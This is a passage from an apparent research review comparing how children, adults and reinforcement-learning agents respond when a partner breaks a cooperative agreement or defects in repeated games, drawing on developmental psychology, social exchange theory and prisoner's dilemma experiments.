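Children hardly ever protested when the puppet left with their permission, and they protested less than half as much when it gave notice as when it left without a word. But with the two ages combined, 62.5% of children later wanted an adult to scold the puppet that had given notice, the same share as when it had said nothing. By that later measure, children treated the commitment much as Gilbert does, as something that one party can't cancel alone. Kachel and colleagues suggest that children at first accepted notice as a conventional excuse, but say they don't know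 why the effect faded.

Another suggested explanation is that five-year-olds protested less because they assumed the puppet had a good reason for leaving. This doesn't fit well with the finding that 75% of five-year-olds wanted an adult to scold the puppet after it walked out. Perhaps older children are just less inclined to object aloud.

The protest rates in both puppet experiments are probably inflated. Kanngiesser and colleagues first had the puppet make silly mistakes, such as drinking from an upside-down cup, and excluded 17 children who never corrected it without prompting. In the bead experiment, an adult prompted children who didn't correct the puppet on their own during the warm-up. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

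The puppet's reason for leaving was deliberately neutral. Kachel and colleagues expect that an urgent reason, such as saving a drowning puppy, would have reduced protest and that a feeble one would have increased it, but they tested neither. They describe an experiment by Banerjee, Bennett and Luke in which children aged four to nine thought a wrongdoer deserved more punishment if he gave no explanation than if he offered an excuse or an apology. Vasil, Provençal and Tomasello, in *Effects of “We”-framing and partner number*, cite research in which three-year-olds understood what counts as a reasonable excuse for abandoning a partner. They also cite work suggesting that children of that age have trouble recognising good reasons for releasing a partner from a commitment.

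In older research, children showed this understanding much later. Kanngiesser and colleagues report that when children were interviewed about stories, only those aged about seven and older considered whether someone had broken a promise by accident. The three-year-olds who taught a partner who didn't know what to do were interacting with that partner themselves, which may be easier than judging a character in a story.

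### What the wronged child does next

*Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, 2009) came closer to measuring whether a child goes on doing her part, which protests and opinions about scolding don't show. An adult either got the child to agree to play a game together or joined the child's game uninvited, and later stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds reacted more often after an agreement, for example by trying to bring the adult back or waiting for the adult to start again. The 24 two-year-olds reacted in much the same way with or without an agreement.

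Children try to bring a partner back well before they seem to understand agreements. Tomasello reports that they do so at 18 months, even when they could succeed without the partner, whereas chimpanzees ignore the partner and try to carry on alone. An attempt to revive the game may therefore show only that the child likes company. Three-year-olds make more attempts after an agreement than without one, which is better evidence of commitment. But an adult who stops playing gains nothing obvious at the child's expense, so this is at most a mild defection.

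Tomasello also describes an experiment in which three-year-olds either made a joint commitment with a partner or just played beside one. Those with a commitment more often repaired damage the partner had done and took over the partner's role when the partner couldn't perform it. They also told on the partner less often. These children persisted after a partner's failure, though a partner who can't do a job hasn't defected.

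In the bead experiment, Kachel and colleagues timed how long children waited before they started on the single beads. Children waited longer if the puppet had left without a word, or had only given notice, than if they had agreed to its leaving. Tomasello's later summary reports the reverse. The puppet gave the same reason when it gave notice as when it asked permission, so the child's consent seems to have made the difference. Kachel and colleagues conclude that children regarded the commitment as binding until both sides had cancelled it. Another possible explanation is that children who hadn't agreed to the puppet's leaving were more inclined to expect it back.

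Another 28 children, 24 of them three-year-olds, never started on the single beads, and the researchers excluded them from everything except a second analysis of protest. Their waiting probably had some cause other than commitment, such as unease about playing alone, because they were split almost evenly among the three groups. Nine had a puppet that left without a word, ten were given notice, and nine gave the puppet permission to leave. The children who gave permission had released their partner, so they had no commitment left to keep.

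The children in the main analysis could also treat the puppet worse themselves, either when they divided the ten beads with it or when they chose whether to play next time with the same puppet or a different one. The way the puppet had left made no detectable difference to either choice. Many children approved of an adult scolding the puppet or withholding its bracelet, but there was no sign that they punished an abrupt departure by keeping more beads. However, 48 children in each condition may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

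Kanngiesser and colleagues had a similar opportunity in the sticker experiment, because the child had to help the same puppet again in the next trial. However, they analysed what the children said, not whether they became less willing to pull the rope. The puppet also handed over the missing stickers after 30 seconds and pretended to have forgotten, which helped maintain the child's trust.

### Keeping one's own side of an agreement

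Most experiments on children's commitments give the child a reason to leave a partner who has done nothing wrong, rather than having the partner break off. Kachel and Tomasello (2019), in *3- and 5-year-old children's adherence to explicit and implicit joint commitments*, had 192 children play a collaborative game in pairs and offered one child in each pair a private reward for opting out. Three-year-olds resisted this bribe more often after an explicit agreement than when playing in parallel. Their resistance was in between when they had no agreement but both children knew that they depended on each other. Five-year-olds resisted more often in both of these conditions than in parallel play, so for them the shared knowledge was enough without an agreement.

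When children leave a joint activity, they tend to acknowledge that they are leaving. In the second experiment by Gräfenhain and colleagues, someone enticed 60 children aged three and four away from an activity with an adult. The children looked at the adult or handed over what they had been playing with more often if they and the adult had agreed to play together.

Promises also help children resist temptation. Kanngiesser and colleagues asked 79 children to help clean up shredded paper, and all agreed. A second adult then tried to lure them away with a marble track. Children who also promised to continue resisted longer, although the difference among three-year-olds alone fell just short of statistical significance.

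In *From what I want to do to what we decided to do*, Winter and Tomasello (2024) left 160 children alone to choose between two kinds of sticker, because an adult who asks for a promise may also punish a child for breaking it. Each child had first named a favourite kind. Other children, who appeared to be on a video call but were in fact recorded, then preferred the other kind. The sticker dispenser had only one turn left. In some cases, the experimenter got the child to agree to the others' choice. Five-year-olds followed that choice more often if they had agreed to it, but three-year-olds did not.

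Saying "we" has a less certain effect. In 2024, Vasil and colleagues had puppets invite two- and three-year-olds over video to play a dull game, telling them either that "we" would play it or that "you" would, while an adult tempted the children with a better game. The "we" wording kept two-year-olds in the dull game for longer but had no reliable effect on three-year-olds, who left readily. Nearly all the children left in the end. The researchers had expected the wording to work only at three. If a sense of "we" creates the obligation, the pronoun alone is evidently not enough to produce it at three, the age when Tomasello expects obligations to begin.

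When a child resists a bribe in these experiments, her partner is still keeping their agreement, so a child who cooperates only as long as her partner does would resist it too. The experiments show that agreements influence children from age three or five, depending on the task, but not whether children would keep an agreement after their partner broke it. Most of the children lived in Germany, and Tomasello accepts that he can't claim his account of development is universal while the detailed evidence comes only from Western, industrialised societies.

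### Retaliation and returned favours

*The shadow of the future promotes cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Blake, Rand and colleagues, 2015) directly recorded what children did after a partner defected. The 64 players, whose average age was 11.6, attended a school in the United States. Some classes played six-round games in which each child kept the same anonymous partner, and others switched partners after every round. Children cooperated more in the six-round games, starting from the first round. The table shows how often children in those games cooperated after each combination of moves in the previous round.

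| Child's own last move | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Cooperation after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 52.8% | 11.1% |
| Defected | 38.9% | 35.2% |
| Either | 44.9% | 27.4% |

In the bottom row, p is about 0.45 and q is about 0.27, so the degree of reciprocity, r, is only about 0.18, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat. But p and q alone describe the children's behavior poorly, because a child's response also depended on the child's own last move. The partner's move made almost no difference to children who had just defected, while r was about 0.42 for those who had just cooperated. Children who had cooperated while their partner defected, like the injured player in round 6, cooperated again only one time in nine.

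After both players had defected, children returned to cooperation about a third of the time. Girls did so in 44.5% of cases and boys in 24.6%, and Blake and colleagues compare the boys' play to grim, the strategy of never cooperating again after a partner defects. This comparison is tentative because only 30 children played the repeated games, and a minority of them were boys. Group averages also can't show which rule each child followed, since a few boys who always defected would lower the boys' rate too.

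This was ordinary play, not a forced-defection test, and the players had made no agreement and couldn't talk to each other. They were harsh towards a defector, whereas children in the bead experiment shared as much with a puppet that had walked out as with one that had asked permission. The age gap of at least five years may explain the difference, as may the lack of an agreement or the narrow choice of moves in a prisoner's dilemma.

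In *Young children display an increase in prosocial donating*, Messer, Burgess and colleagues (2017) studied pairs of children aged three to eight. One child chose whether the partner would get a better or a worse reward, without giving up anything herself, and they swapped roles after eight choices. Children whose partner had been generous were more generous in return, although the link was weak. Two days later, the researchers trained the first child to choose the better reward almost every time. The second child then chose generously 67% of the time, up from 54%. This is similar to testing whether an agent resumes cooperating when its partner does, and the children did so only in part. A mechanical device that delivered the same rewards had no such effect, so the children were responding to their partner's choices, not just to the rewards.

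The ages at which children begin to retaliate and to return favours don't by themselves show that they learn to retaliate first. According to the review by Messer and colleagues, two-year-olds often hand out rewards at random, and three-year-olds reciprocate in some experiments but not in others. By five, children respond in kind to both generosity and stinginess. Tomasello cites an experiment in which five-year-olds gave up resources to punish a partner who shared unequally. To find out which comes first, an experimenter would need to let the same children respond to one partner who had helped them and another who had harmed them, with both responses requiring the same sacrifice. Messer and colleagues did not do this, and choosing a worse reward for someone is only a mild form of harm.

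Children's views of retaliation also change between the ages of three and six. *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* (Tietz, Warneken and Grueneisen, 2025) describes an experiment by Wörle and Paulus in which three- and four-year-olds generally disliked selfish people. Five- and six-year-olds condemned someone for refusing to share with a person who had shared before, but not for refusing a person who had been selfish. The older children judged much like the observers in some reputation models, who excuse defection against a defector.

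Tietz and colleagues told 48 children aged five to eight about a child who could peek during a guessing game to win a sticker for someone else. The children condemned peeking, even if the other person had done the guesser a favour. Another 184 children played the game themselves. In each of three rounds, an adult partner either gave the child one of her own stickers or kept them all, and the child then had a minute alone with the chance to peek. Children cheated more often for the partner who had shared. They cheated most often in the last round, which they knew was the last, so they were probably not seeking future favours. In a dice game afterwards, the two groups no longer differed significantly, perhaps because the children felt they had repaid the debt.

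This bears on Tomasello's dispute with theories that derive obligation from tit-for-tat. He thinks children return favours out of something more like gratitude than obligation, because young children who fail to return one typically don't apologise or make excuses. Tietz and colleagues think a sense of debt fits their results better, though they don't rule out gratitude. If they are right, children can feel they owe something after an unprompted gift, without having agreed to anything. Tomasello could reply that the child and the adult were already playing together, since the child's guesses also won stickers for the adult.

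Children in this experiment who said that cheating is wrong still cheated for someone who had been kind to them. A child's opinion in the bead study that a puppet deserves a scolding is therefore weak evidence of how she would treat the puppet herself.

### What Tomasello's account predicts after a defection

Suppose two players who can send messages and leave the game have agreed to cooperate for ten rounds, and one defects in round 5. On Tomasello's account, the injured player should first object, both to the broken agreement and to the lost points. If the defector apologizes or gives a good excuse, the two should carry on. If the defector ignores the protest, the injured player should eventually leave. Had the players had no agreement and no sense of acting together, the injured player should at most complain about the lost points. If the defector had asked for and received permission,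 the injured player should not complain.

The account is less definite about whether the injured player should cooperate in round 6 while waiting for a reply. The younger children's attempts to bring a partner back suggest some patience, but the older children who couldn't object mostly defected. In a game without messages, defecting in round 6 isn't evidence against the account, since it may be the only way to protest.

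In a game where players can send messages and leave, an agent's behavior would not fit Tomasello's account if it defected in return without sending a message, or treated a partner who misunderstood the rules like one who cheated. Nor would it fit if the agent kept cooperating indefinitely with a partner who ignored every protest, because protest in Tomasello's account carries the threat of finding someone else.

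## Social exchange theory and experiments with adults

Social exchange theory, which sociologists developed around 1960, explains cooperation by what each party gets from the other and what each could get elsewhere. A threat to find another partner therefore means little if no other partner is available. On this view, someone who stays after a partner defects may be loyal or may have no better alternative.

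### What keeps an exchange going

Homans (1958), in *Social Behavior as Exchange*, began with behavioural psychology. A pigeon that gets corn for pecking a target will peck it again. If the corn stops coming, the pigeon pecks less and less, though it may take a long time to stop altogether. Homans thought that people influence each other in much the same way, with each person's behaviour reinforcing the other's. He defined profit as reward minus cost, and counted the value of any alternative a person gives up as a cost. People are most likely to change their behaviour when their profit is lowest.

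If social exchange theory is right, one defection should matter little in a long and rewarding relationship, because it removes one reward out of many. A better offer from someone else should matter even if nobody has defected, because staying means giving it up. The theory therefore uses the same rule to explain why people leave partners who cheat them and partners who have done nothing wrong.

Homans drew on experiments by Stanley Schachter, who studied how groups treat a member who departs from the group's standards. At first the others talked to this person more, to get him to change. If he didn't, they began to withhold their approval. In the most close-knit groups they also ended up talking to him less, and those who rejected him most strongly talked to him least. This is the order Tomasello describes, with pressure first and exclusion later, although a dissenter isn't quite a defector.

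Another of Homans's examples comes from Peter Blau's study of sixteen agents in a federal law-enforcement agency. The agents were supposed to take difficult questions to their supervisor, but they feared looking incompetent and asked each other instead. Skilled agents gave up time to advise the others and gained prestige in return. One or two skilled agents refused to help, and their colleagues had little to do with them and didn't much like them. The colleagues' response is closer to withdrawal than to retaliation in kind.

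In *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964), Blau describes social exchange as voluntary action people take because they expect something in return. Unlike a buyer and seller, people exchanging favours don't specify what the return should be or when it is due. That makes defection harder to recognise than in a prisoner's dilemma, since a friend who hasn't returned a favour may still do so later.

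*The Norm of Reciprocity* (Gouldner, 1960) distinguishes the fact that people exchange benefits from the folk belief that they do and the moral norm that they should. Gouldner suggests that this norm is one of the few universal components of moral codes. At a minimum, it requires people to help, and not injure, those who have helped them. It also has a negative form, which calls for returning injuries, and the encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of* likewise includes negative reactions to bad treatment. Someone who retaliates may therefore be following a norm, just as someone who keeps a promise is. But if a partner has cooperated four times and defected once, the injured player has both benefits and an injury to return, and the norm doesn't specify which should come first.

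### Dependence and alternatives

Social exchange theory takes its account of how alternatives affect dependence from Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). One person depends on another more if she cares more about what the other provides, and less if she can easily get it elsewhere. Emerson defined A's power over B as the extent to which B depends on A.

His main example is two children who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally and probably take turns. When a third child moves in nearby and befriends only one of them, the one with two playmates depends less on the old playmate and slowly comes to dominate her, possibly without either noticing why. The old playmate now has to put up with more if she wants to keep playing.

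Emerson lists four changes that can restore the balance. The weaker party can lose interest in what the stronger one provides, or find it elsewhere. She can also make the stronger party value the relationship more, for example by giving him status. Or she can join with others in her position, as workers do by forming a union, so that he can no longer play them off against each other. If the stronger party has just defected, the first two changes lead towards withdrawal and the last could support sanctioning. Retaliation in kind isn't on the list, because defecting in return changes neither how much she needs him nor who else is available.

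Emerson also describes cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes her own values so that giving in hurts less, but the imbalance remains. To an observer, she looks like she is keeping a commitment. Offering her a good alternative might distinguish dependence from commitment, since a partner who stayed only out of dependence should then leave.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma provides a numerical example. Suppose a player whose partner has defected expects that, if she keeps cooperating, her partner will cooperate in a fraction f of the remaining rounds. She will then average 3f points a round. If the only alternative is mutual defection, which gives her 1 point a round, she does better by cooperating when f is above one third. If she could instead move to a new partner and earn 2 points a round, f would have to be above two thirds. She would therefore stay with a partner who defects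 in one round out of ten in either case, but would stay with one who defects half the time only if she had no other partner available.

So exchange theory doesn't predict a single response in round 6. The response depends on the value of the relationship, the alternatives, and the partner's record, which is the best guide to f. Retaliation makes sense if it is likely to raise f, and leaving makes sense if someone else offers more.

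### Traders who stay together

Experiments on exchange mostly study how people first become attached to a partner. Kollock (1994), in *The Emergence of Exchange Structures*, tested whether uncertainty leads to this attachment. He had in mind the markets for rice and rubber, where a buyer can easily judge the quality of rice but has to trust the seller of raw rubber. In the experiment, traders who were uncertain about quality were more likely to settle on a partner who had proved trustworthy, while those who could check the goods stayed open to new partners.

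This finding suggests two opposite responses to a defection. Someone who can't judge strangers has more reason to keep a familiar partner after one bad trade. But they chose that partner for being honest, and the defection casts doubt on that honesty. Rating systems may weaken the attachment by helping buyers judge which strangers are reliable. *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange* makes this point about platforms such as eBay and Airbnb, where ratings help strangers cooperate but remove some of the uncertainty that leads people to form stable relationships.

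Agreements can have a similar effect. Linda Molm and colleagues compared two kinds of exchange in *Risk and trust in social exchange* (2000). In negotiated exchange, partners agree on terms first. In reciprocal exchange, each gives something without knowing whether the other will return it. The classical exchange theorists had proposed that trust grows more easily without explicit negotiation or binding agreements, because people can show they are trustworthy only when they could have cheated. The experiment supported them, with reciprocal exchange producing more trust and stronger emotional commitment to the partner.

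This complicates the idea that agreements commit people to each other. A binding agreement prevents defection, so keeping it reveals little about either party. A non-binding agreement, like those in the experiments with children, still allows defection and may not have this effect.

Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon found that negotiation can also create attachment. In their experiments, people who repeatedly reached agreements with the same partner came to value the relationship itself, and tended to stay even when someone else offered an equal or slightly better deal. A player who only compared f with the alternatives would not do this. As with the children who turned down a bribe, though, the partner had done nothing wrong.

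The psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues studied responses to bad behaviour, mainly among couples. They distinguished exit (leaving or actively harming the relationship), voice (discussing the problem), loyalty (waiting for things to improve) and neglect (letting the relationship decline). They used the term accommodation for choosing voice or loyalty when one feels like hitting back. More committed people reported more of it. In Rusbult's theory, people are more committed if they are satisfied, have invested a lot in the relationship and have poor alternatives. Having poor alternatives is close to what Emerson called dependence. Much of the evidence comes from people's own accounts, and they may report behaving better than they do. "Commitment" here also means attachment and an intention to stay, and it doesn't require a particular agreement that a partner could break.

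### When a defection may be an accident

The clearest evidence on what adults do after a defection comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play in a Harvard laboratory. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Players then started a new game with someone they had not played before.

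In the main sessions, a computer reversed each chosen move with a probability of 1/8. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer reversed their own move, but never when it reversed their partner's. A player who saw a defection therefore couldn't tell whether the partner had intended it. The researchers analysed the last four games of each session, by which point players had had time to learn.

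When cooperation returned only 1.5 times its cost, players cooperated in 32% of rounds. At that ratio, both players always defecting is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player could gain by changing theirs alone. At the higher ratios, where cooperation can also be an equilibrium, players cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds.

Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency and forgiveness. They define leniency as cooperating straight after a partner's first defection, which is q measured at that one point, and forgiveness as returning to cooperation after having defected in response. Players were lenient 63% to 67% of the time at the three higher ratios and less than 30% of the time at the lowest. They forgave in about a third of cases at the two highest ratios and in less than a fifth at the two lowest.

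Some sessions kept the highest ratio and changed only the error rate:

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Rounds with cooperation | Cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players were much more patient when a defection could have been an accident. They were clearly more lenient at the lower error rate than with no errors, but the difference between the higher error rate and no errors just missed statistical significance. In the questionnaire afterwards, many players wrote that they had given the partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. Players never learned whether a particular defection was an accident, so they were responding only to the possibility of one.

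How reasonable it is to excuse a defection as a mistake depends on the partner's record up to that point. Suppose players accidentally make the opposite of their intended move 1/8 of the time. A player who always means to cooperate is then 343 times as likely to cooperate for four rounds and defect in the fifth as a player who always means to defect. If the partner defects in the first round, the player who always means to defect is 7 times as likely to have made that move. This calculation leaves out partners who cooperate for a while and then deliberately defect.

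The researchers estimated which of 20 strategies best explained each set of choices, allowing for occasional lapses. In the games with errors, about two thirds of players seemed to look back more than one round. A common strategy was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Some players used versions of grim that waited for two or three bad rounds before defecting permanently. Generous tit-for-tat instead forgives each defection with some probability. It is hard to distinguish from these strategies in short games, but a further analysis suggested that most of the leniency came from longer memory. A single value of q is misleading for players like these, because it is high after one defection and low after the next.

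In every session with errors, an estimated 6% of players at most cooperated regardless of what their partner did. The estimate was 24% without errors, but players whose partners never defected had no chance to show how they would respond to defection.

### Whether patience paid

The researchers simulated how each strategy would do against the mixture of strategies that people used. The table compares the least and most rewarding versions of the game, both with an error rate of 1/8.

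| Strategy | Share of players, ratio 1.5 | Expected payoff, ratio 1.5 | Share of players, ratio 4 | Expected payoff, ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0% | −1.25 | 6% | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.40 | 7% | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 1.53 | 20% | 29.67 |
| Grim | 14% | 3.02 | 4% | 23.99 |
| Always defect | 29% | 3.73 | 23% | 21.04 |

At the high ratio, grim earned about a fifth less than tit-for-two-tats because it ended good partnerships over accidental defections. At the low ratio, grim earned more than tit-for-two-tats, and the least patient strategies did best. Lenient strategies earned more when cooperation was valuable and enough other people were willing to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't show that leniency is a good policy everywhere.

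Almost nobody exploited tit-for-two-tats by alternating between cooperating and defecting. The best exploitative strategy the researchers considered would have earned only 0.2% more than tit-for-two-tats at the high ratio, so players had little to gain by discovering it.

Always-defect was still common at the high ratio, although it did worst of the strategies in the table. At that ratio, 16% of players defected in more than 85% of all their rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that habitual defectors never learned that they could have gained by cooperating. Defecting is the best response to a partner who will defect anyway, and someone who hardly ever cooperates won't find out that others would have cooperated in return. Across the sessions with the higher error rate, players carried some of their experience over to the next partner, opening with cooperation 72% of the time if their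 previous partner had done so and 65% if not.

In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand tested whether lenient players were simply more altruistic by also giving players money to divide with a stranger who could not respond. People who gave more in this task were not more lenient, and the researchers concluded that altruism was not the main reason for leniency when cooperation was profitable. This fits exchange theory well, since players seem to have been lenient because the relationship was worth keeping. It gives little support to the idea that they felt bound to their partners, but they had no agreement and could not talk, so nothing in the game would have created such a bond.

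Camerer and colleagues replicated the main finding of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016, according to FORRT's catalogue of replication studies. But the design leaves out much of what exchange theory is about, because players could not leave a partner who defected. The 11-year-olds in the experiment by Blake and colleagues could not leave either. They were much less lenient than the adults in the games without errors, but their payoffs were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of age.

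### What each account predicts

The table shows what the accounts imply for a player who has been cooperating with a partner and can send messages, assuming the player knows whether the defection was accidental. The entries for the formal models combine generous tit-for-tat, which the gradient learners reached without agreements, with the revenge strategy that did best in the agreement model by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues.

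| Case | Tomasello's developmental account | Exchange theory | Formal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accidental defection | Accepts the explanation and carries on | Carries on, since the partner's value has hardly changed | Generous tit-for-tat forgives with probability q; revenge defects from then on unless the partner pays enough compensation as an apology |
| One deliberate defection | Protests, then carries on if the partner apologises or gives a good reason | Presses the partner to change if the relationship is valuable; may leave if someone else is as good | The same as for an accident |
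| Repeated defection, no other partner | Protests and loses respect for the partner; no firm prediction about cooperating | Stays as long as the relationship pays more than ending it, but may care less about it | Generous tit-for-tat keeps forgiving a fraction q of defections; revenge always defects |
| Repeated defection, another partner available | Leaves once the partner has ignored the protests | Leaves as soon as the other partner offers more | No prediction in most models, because players can't change partners |

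The first two rows separate the formal models from the other accounts. An experimenter could repeat the Harvard game but tell players which defections were accidents. Neither generous tit-for-tat nor revenge uses that information, so a player following either rule would respond the same way to accidental and deliberate defections. If people responded differently, that would count against these models as descriptions of people, though a model whose players could see intentions might well produce the difference.

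Tomasello's account is harder to distinguish from exchange theory, because both predict that people will overlook accidents and eventually leave habitual defectors. The best test is a single deliberate defection. Suppose the partner defects in round 5, and from round 6 the player can switch to someone new. The experimenter varies whether the new partner would bring 1 point a round or 3, and whether the original pair had made a non-binding agreement. Exchange theory predicts that many more players will leave when the new partner would bring 3 points, and that they may leave without complaining first. Tomasello's account predicts that players with an agreement will usually protest before leaving, even when the new partner would bring 3 points, and will appeal to the agreement in their protest.

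The two accounts may also predict different effects of an agreement on how often players leave. Under exchange theory, players should leave more often when a partner breaks an explicit agreement, because she has shown herself to be less reliable than a partner who never made one. If the agreement instead creates a bond that both partners want to repair, players should wait longer for an apology. Lawler and Yoon's findings make the two accounts harder to distinguish, because a history of successful agreements can also create attachment. All pairs should therefore play the same four cooperative rounds, whether or not they had an agreement.

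When a player has no alternative partner, exchange theory and the revenge strategy predict different responses to repeated defection only if the partner still provides something. Cooperating with a constant defector earns 0 points, so any selfish player would stop. But if the partner defects every third round, a player who always cooperates averages 2 points a round, compared with 1 for mutual defection. If retaliating would end the partner's cooperation, exchange theory predicts that the player will tolerate the defections, but will leave if a new partner offers 2.5 points a round. A player following the revenge strategy would defect after the first breach and earn less.

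All of these tests depend on fixing beforehand what counts as a reward. Otherwise a new reward can be added to fit the result, as Homans did when discussing an experiment by H. B. Gerard. Some people in the experiment held to an opinion that the rest of their group rejected. Acceptance by the group could not explain this, so Homans added a second reward, the maintenance of one's personal integrity, which Gerard had not mentioned. If keeping one's word is rewarding in the same way, a player who turns down 3 points to stay with a defector has also maximised her profit, and no result could count against exchange theory. To test the theory, an experimenter has to state the value of each option in points before the game begins and accept a refusal of the better offer as evidence against it.

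## Reinforcement learners whose partner defects

The programmer defines a reinforcement learner's reward before training begins, so there is no dispute afterwards about what counted as a reward. If the agent keeps cooperating with a partner who defects, the cause must be the reward, what the agent encountered during training, or a rule that a researcher built in. A preference for personal integrity can explain the cooperation only if someone coded it into the agent.

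In several systems, researchers chose how the agent would respond to a defection, and the agent learned the details. Such systems can show that a rule works, but not that agents would come to follow it without being given it. Agents whose response nobody specified provide better evidence of what agents learn on their own, although their behaviour is harder to interpret. The learners in this section have no language and make no agreements.

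Ordinary selfish training rarely makes a pair of learners reciprocate. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) had 100 pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each learner could see both players' last moves. That is enough information to play tit-for-tat, a version of grim, or win-stay-lose-shift. The games began as if both players had just cooperated, but all 100 pairs ended in mutual defection. Their explanation is that a reciprocal strategy is complicated and benefits a learner only if its partner has one too, while defecting is simple.

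### Tit-for-tat as a design

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built reciprocity into their agents. This is difficult outside the prisoner's dilemma because most games have no single move that counts as defecting. In their Coin Game, two players walk around a small board where coins of two colours appear. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone for the whole game.

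The agent learned to defect and to cooperate by training twice against a copy of itself. When each copy received only its own points, both took coins of either colour and their combined score was close to zero. When each received the sum of both players' points, they learned to collect only their own colour. The finished agent has both policies and a rule for switching between them.

The agent starts by cooperating. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner stands to gain from that move than from the cooperative one, and adds the difference to a running balance. Once the balance passes a threshold, set at 1 in the Coin Game, the agent simulates how many turns of selfish play it would take for the partner to lose more than four times the balance. It plays selfishly for that many turns, then resets the balance to zero and cooperates again. For example, if the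 partner had gained 2 points by taking coins, the agent would play selfishly for long enough that the partner's expected loss exceeded 8 points.

The table shows the average number of points a partner earned in 1,000 turns with each kind of agent.

| The agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always plays selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 69 | 108 |
| Always plays selfishly | −56 | 2 |
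| Generalised tit-for-tat | 66 | 33 |

Only the tit-for-tat agent gives its partner a reason to cooperate. A selfish partner still earns 33 points against it, probably in part because the agent resumes cooperating after every punishment. The agent uses the threshold and the multiplier because its estimates are rough. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a strict version of grim, which stopped cooperating for good after any departure from its own version of cooperative play. Two of these agents earned 2 points each when paired, compared with 63 each for two tit-for-tat agents. Separately trained agents cooperate in slightly different ways, and the strict agents treated those differences as defections.

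This design requires the agent to see what its partner does. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) removes that requirement with a successor that tracks only its own reward. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above a threshold, and plays selfishly otherwise. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn if both cooperated and what it would earn if only it cooperated.

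With Axelrod's payoffs, those two values are 3 and 0. If the threshold is a quarter of the way from 3 to 0, it is 2.25. After four rounds of mutual cooperation and a defection by the partner in round 5, the agent's average is 12/5, or 2.4, so it cooperates in round 6. If the partner defects again, the average drops to 2 and the agent defects in round 7. If the partner cooperates in that round, the agent gets 5 points, its average rises to 17/7, or about 2.43, and it cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this giving flowers to apologise, and it works much like the costly apologies in the agreement models.

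The rule also becomes more tolerant as the relationship continues. After 100 cooperative rounds, the same agent would accept 34 defections in a row before responding. Exchange theory similarly predicts that one bad turn matters little to people in a long and rewarding relationship, but few people would be this patient. Peysakhovich and Lerer's working version uses a threshold that changes over time, calculated from simulated games.

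Judging a partner by results can fail when luck affects those results. In a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, partners did 3.3 points a game better by cooperating with the outcome-based agent than by cheating it. Peysakhovich and Lerer then raised the loss to 20 points but applied it only one time in ten. The average harm was the same, but in games of 1,000 steps the agent often noticed it too late, and partners did 5.7 points better by cheating. With the earlier tit-for-tat agent, which looks at the partner's actions, partners did about 2.5 points better by cooperating in both versions.

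Bad luck can also make a cooperative partner appear to defect. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a game in which someone divides money by choosing between a die that usually gives an even split and one that usually doesn't. If the fair die produces an unfair split, the outcome-based agent counts this as a defection, while an agent that looks at the choice of die does not. In the experiment they cite, people also relied heavily on the outcome.

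### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Other early methods built in reciprocity differently. In opponent shaping, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent chooses its moves partly for their effect on what its partner will learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that this may require knowing how the partner updates its strategy. According to *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), Eccles and colleagues (2019) instead adjusted the agent's own reward based on an estimate of how sociable its partner was.

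Morri and colleagues' agent also switches between two policies, but it never sees its partner's reward and doesn't need separate training beforehand. "Q" usually denotes an agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from a move.

1. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each move it might make.
2. It estimates how good the result would be for the partner by swapping the two roles in its own estimate of value. This assumes that the partner's game has the same logic as its own, though the exact payoffs can differ.
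3. It learns two policies at once. The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own value plus a weighted share of the partner's estimated value, and the defecting policy maximises its own value minus such a share.
4. In play, the agent begins with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, it compares the value of the outcome with what it would have expected from a partner who followed the agent's own cooperative policy. It adds any shortfall to a running total. A better outcome than expected lowers the total, though never below zero.
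5. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for K steps, where the researchers choose K. It resets the total to zero and keeps no count during these steps.
6. After K steps it goes back to the cooperative policy, whatever the partner has done in the meantime.

The partner's estimated value is the same on both sides of the comparison in step 4, so it cancels out. The total therefore measures the agent's own losses, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's balance measures the partner's gains. Old defections can also keep counting toward the total. If the cooperative policy always cooperates, a partner who cooperates only meets expectations, which leaves the total unchanged. Suppose each defection adds 3 and the threshold is 5. The agent punishes the second defection but not the first, even if a hundred cooperative rounds separate them. A forced-defection test with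 one defection would then show complete forgiveness, and a test with two would show forgiveness half the time. If the cooperative policy sometimes defected, the total could fall again.

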